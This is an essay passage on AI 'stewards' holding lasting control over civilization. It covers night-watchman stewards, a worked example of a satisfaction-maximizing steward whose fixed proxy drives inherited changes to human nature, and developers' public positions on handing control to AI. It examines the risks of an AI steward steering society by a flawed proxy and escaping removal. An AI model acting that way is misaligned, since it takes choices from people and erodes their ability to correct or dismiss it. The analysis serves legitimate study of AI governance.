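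A night-watchman steward would have much less reason than Alexander's "God" to redesign society. It might intercept missiles, stop engineered epidemics and prevent military coups without any view about how people should live. Its proxy would also need to cover far less, because it would only have to recognize attacks. It wouldn't need to know how much friendship is worth compared with knowledge, as a steward that arranges the whole world would.

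Recognizing an attack can still require moral judgment. *AI 2040* also proposes rules for governing space, and says that a superintelligent system might need to think hard about what counts as torture or slavery. One open question is which experiences are negative. Suppose a company creates a million digital accountants who love accounting, never want to stop and would refuse freedom if offered it. Some people would call them slaves, and others would call them contented employees. The watchman would have to either free them or leave them at work, and its decision would apply to every similar mind made later.

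Even if an AI steward only protected people and left other choices to them, those people could take the world to extreme states themselves, by designing new minds or permanently claiming other star systems. If the steward stopped them, it would be making many of the choices it was supposed to leave to them. If it let them go ahead, the world would become unfamiliar, but no single flawed value function would determine the result. Someone who disliked one settlement might approve of another. That would be a considerable advantage over having a steward shape every settlement to suit the same proxy.

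A watchman that nobody could remove would be unprecedented too. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover to a godlike AI, or how most of humanity would consent to it. Her objection is weaker against a watchman, because voters could still decide taxes and school policy. But they could not dismiss the watchman if they came to disagree with its definition of slavery.

### Whether demand levels off

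People might never ask a steward for an extreme world, because a limited amount of resources would satisfy most of their wants. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as people became richer, so the population may stop growing. If total demand levelled off, a steward serving that demand would have little reason to settle other stars.

Carlsmith considers a related hope, that people's selfish desires will level off and more impartial values will then guide their choices. He calls this a convenient and substantive assumption, and asks whether developers could make an AI system's values level off too. If selfish desires did level off, the outcome might also be more extreme, because once everyone was comfortable, people with impartial and unlimited goals, such as creating as much happiness as possible, would have the strongest reasons to use the remaining resources.

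A small group of people whose wants keep growing could eventually control most resources. Suppose 99.9 per cent of people want no more than they have, while the rest start with a thousandth of all resources and use 2 per cent more each year. The smaller group would use as much as everyone else combined after about 350 years, and about 400,000 times as much after 1,000 years. Levelling off therefore keeps a whole civilization in familiar states only if nearly everyone does it or somebody restrains the exceptions.

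The other 99.9 per cent might not mind if the expanding group used only distant resources, because life on Earth could go on much as before. They would lose something only if they cared what happened elsewhere or if the group later threatened them.

### How quickly institutions let the world change

Laws, professions and organizations also slow change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on what AI can do.

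In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight more to test and approve. An AI system that discovered it in an afternoon would reduce the total from twelve years to about eight. To save much more time, people would have to change how they test drugs.

Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether researchers could test drugs faster, perhaps partly by computer simulation, and how regulators would need to change. They think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform, so their view gives no assurance that society will stay familiar. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which eventually changed most of daily life.

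MacAskill and Moorhouse think that settling other star systems looks feasible and even likely if humanity survives, and that an explosive industrial expansion driven by AI could bring it about within years or decades.

Such an expansion could happen if robots removed the limit that human labor currently places on growth. A second factory adds little if nobody is available to work in it. But if robots can run factories that make more robots and factories, the workforce can grow as fast as production. If those robots and factories could build a copy of themselves in a year, the industrial economy would double every year until materials, energy or space ran out.

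The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they may apply to different parts of the economy. A new drug has to be tested in patients, whose bodies take time to respond. Robots building solar panels in a desert or on the Moon would face fewer such delays, though they would still need land and permits. People might therefore see the work of doctors and teachers change slowly while industry grew enormously elsewhere.

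The forecasts differ mainly on when the world will change. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. The table shows how long energy use would take to reach two physical limits at different growth rates.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Time until use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | Time until use equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 460 years | 1,500 years |
| 10% | 95 years | 320 years |
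| 100% | 13 years | 44 years |

These are not forecasts, because an economy can grow without using more energy. But energy use on Earth cannot keep growing even at 2 per cent, because the waste heat would make the planet too hot to live on well before the date in the middle column. Within a few centuries, people would have to stop increasing their energy use or move much of it off Earth. Slow institutions could give people several more centuries to decide what they wanted, which would be extremely valuable, but scale would still eventually become a problem.

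Institutions might also weaken as AI improves. *How to make the future better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need human labor for their economies or armies. A government that needs workers and soldiers has to worry about strikes and mutinies. If machines did both jobs, it could more easily ignore courts and elections. A steward with lasting control over resources could also change the institutions that were meant to slow it down. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that work for many separate organizations than about a steward with authority over all of them.

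### A steward for health and satisfaction

Suppose people tell an AI steward to raise health and life satisfaction while respecting existing laws, courts and elections. It measures health in years of healthy life, and satisfaction by asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. It makes reasonable improvements instead of searching for the highest possible score.

In the first year, the steward shortens waiting lists, reads scans and warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. It may also discover new drugs, but hardly any patients receive them because trials have only begun. Average satisfaction rises from 6.5 to 6.6. People argue about whether to spend more on hip replacements or on treating depression, and ministers and voters settle the question as they do now.

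The proxy already has a flaw. If the least satisfied 1 per cent of people, who rate their lives at 2, died, the average rating would rise from 6.5 to about 6.55. In familiar conditions this flaw would be fairly easy to catch, because the deaths would also lower the health score, and doctors, relatives and courts would object.

After a generation, the steward has made most of the easy improvements to people's circumstances, and average satisfaction is 7.5. Researchers then find a safe change to an embryo's genes that makes the future child rate their life about one point higher, whatever happens to them. The child would pass the change on to later generations. No remaining improvement in housing or medicine would raise the score nearly as much.

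The first decision in the example for which present values give no agreed answer is whether to offer this change to parents. People already disagree about many medical questions, such as assisted dying, but there the patient can usually say what they want, and each country can revise its rules after seeing the results. An adult could choose whether to take a pill with the same effect, but an embryo cannot choose. The person it became would probably be glad of the change, but only because the change had made them easier to satisfy.

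Moral theories that agreed about waiting lists now give different answers. A hedonist would ask whether the child would feel better or merely give a higher rating. Some desire-satisfaction theorists would approve of creating a person whose wishes were easier to meet, while others would object to choosing a person's wishes for them. An objective-list theorist might worry that contented people would stay in bad marriages or put up with injustice. Many countries ban inherited genetic changes, partly because nobody yet knows how to make them safely, but that reason no longer applies here.

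Existing institutions could delay the decision. A parliament could ban the change for ten years while people discussed it, and a steward that obeyed the law would wait. But parents who wanted the change might travel to a country that allowed it, and the delay would settle the question for children born during the ban.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, this decision might come much later than a generation from now. Researchers would have to wait for the first children with the change to grow old before they could show it was safe over a lifetime, so people would have many decades to think about the decision.

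If industry grew explosively, people might first have to decide whether digital people counted, perhaps within a few years. Suppose the steward could create 80 billion digital people who all rated their lives at 10. Adding them to 8 billion humans with an average of 7.5 would raise the overall average to about 9.8 without making any human more satisfied. If digital people counted, they would also outnumber human voters by ten to one.

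After a thousand years, the society would be unfamiliar at either pace. That alone would not mean the steward had failed, since someone from the year 1026 would be just as astonished by the present world. But a steward acting on a fixed proxy would tend to push in the same direction each time. Suppose some trait, such as how easily people are satisfied, changes by one unit in each of the 33 generations in a thousand years. If each change is as likely to be an increase as a decrease, the trait will typically end up about six units from where it began. If the steward increases the trait every time because that raises its score, the trait will end up 33 units away.

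Some changes, such as the growth of literacy, have continued in one direction for centuries, so real history is not a series of coin tosses. People could tell the steward to stop, but by then they would be descended from people whom earlier decisions had made easier to satisfy. Their approval would therefore be poor evidence that those decisions were right.

In this example, the steward obeys the law and never looks for the best possible world. The world still reaches an extreme state because new abilities become available, and it stays there because the changes are permanent. A limit on how hard the steward searches would help only if its designers counted inherited changes to human nature as a departure from familiar behavior before anyone could make such changes.

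### What developers say about ceding control

No major developer publicly proposes a steward with lasting control over civilization. The developers' public dispute in November 2026 was mainly about how many decisions people should eventually leave to AI. Mills reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

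This comparison works well for tasks that people can observe many times. Researchers can compare deaths per million miles for each kind of driver, because both use similar roads and everyone agrees that a crash is bad. They could compare doctors with AI systems in the same way during the steward's first year. They couldn't do this for the decision about embryos, because people would disagree about which results counted as successes.

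Mills quotes Amodei as saying that society should want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* also describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using judgments derived from human values. An AI system with that job would be quite close to a steward. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

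In his reply to Axios, he distinguished between an AI system that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. According to Castro, he compared government by AI to autocracy and said that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. His distinction is useful, but the steward in the example began with medical tasks and ended up facing a decision about what future people should be like. To maintain the distinction, designers would have to tell the system which decisions to leave to people, including some that nobody had foreseen.

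Some of Amodei's critics reject his reply. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. The company says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei in turn accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning that they talk about human control but barely change what they build. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

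Training a steward not to undermine human oversight would help with permanence, if it worked, because people could stop a steward that had begun to do harm. It would help less with new abilities, because people would still have to recognize when to stop the steward and agree to do it.

OpenAI's Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also want AI developers to agree to limit the intelligence of superintelligent systems and to put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Such limits might delay AI's ability to design minds or settle other stars, giving people more time to decide what they want. They would work only if every capable developer kept to them.

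Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force behind society. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry don't necessarily agree that this outcome is good, and urged his audience to reject the consensus. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture and giving his own views, Ball considers how people can keep control of their institutions.

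The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies sincerely reject handover but have no better plan. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so that people stay in control and aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz objects that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a limit. Mowshowitz considers every alternative worse than handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

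People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters could then keep the legal right to refuse the change to embryos, but most of what they knew about its effects would come from the steward that had proposed it.
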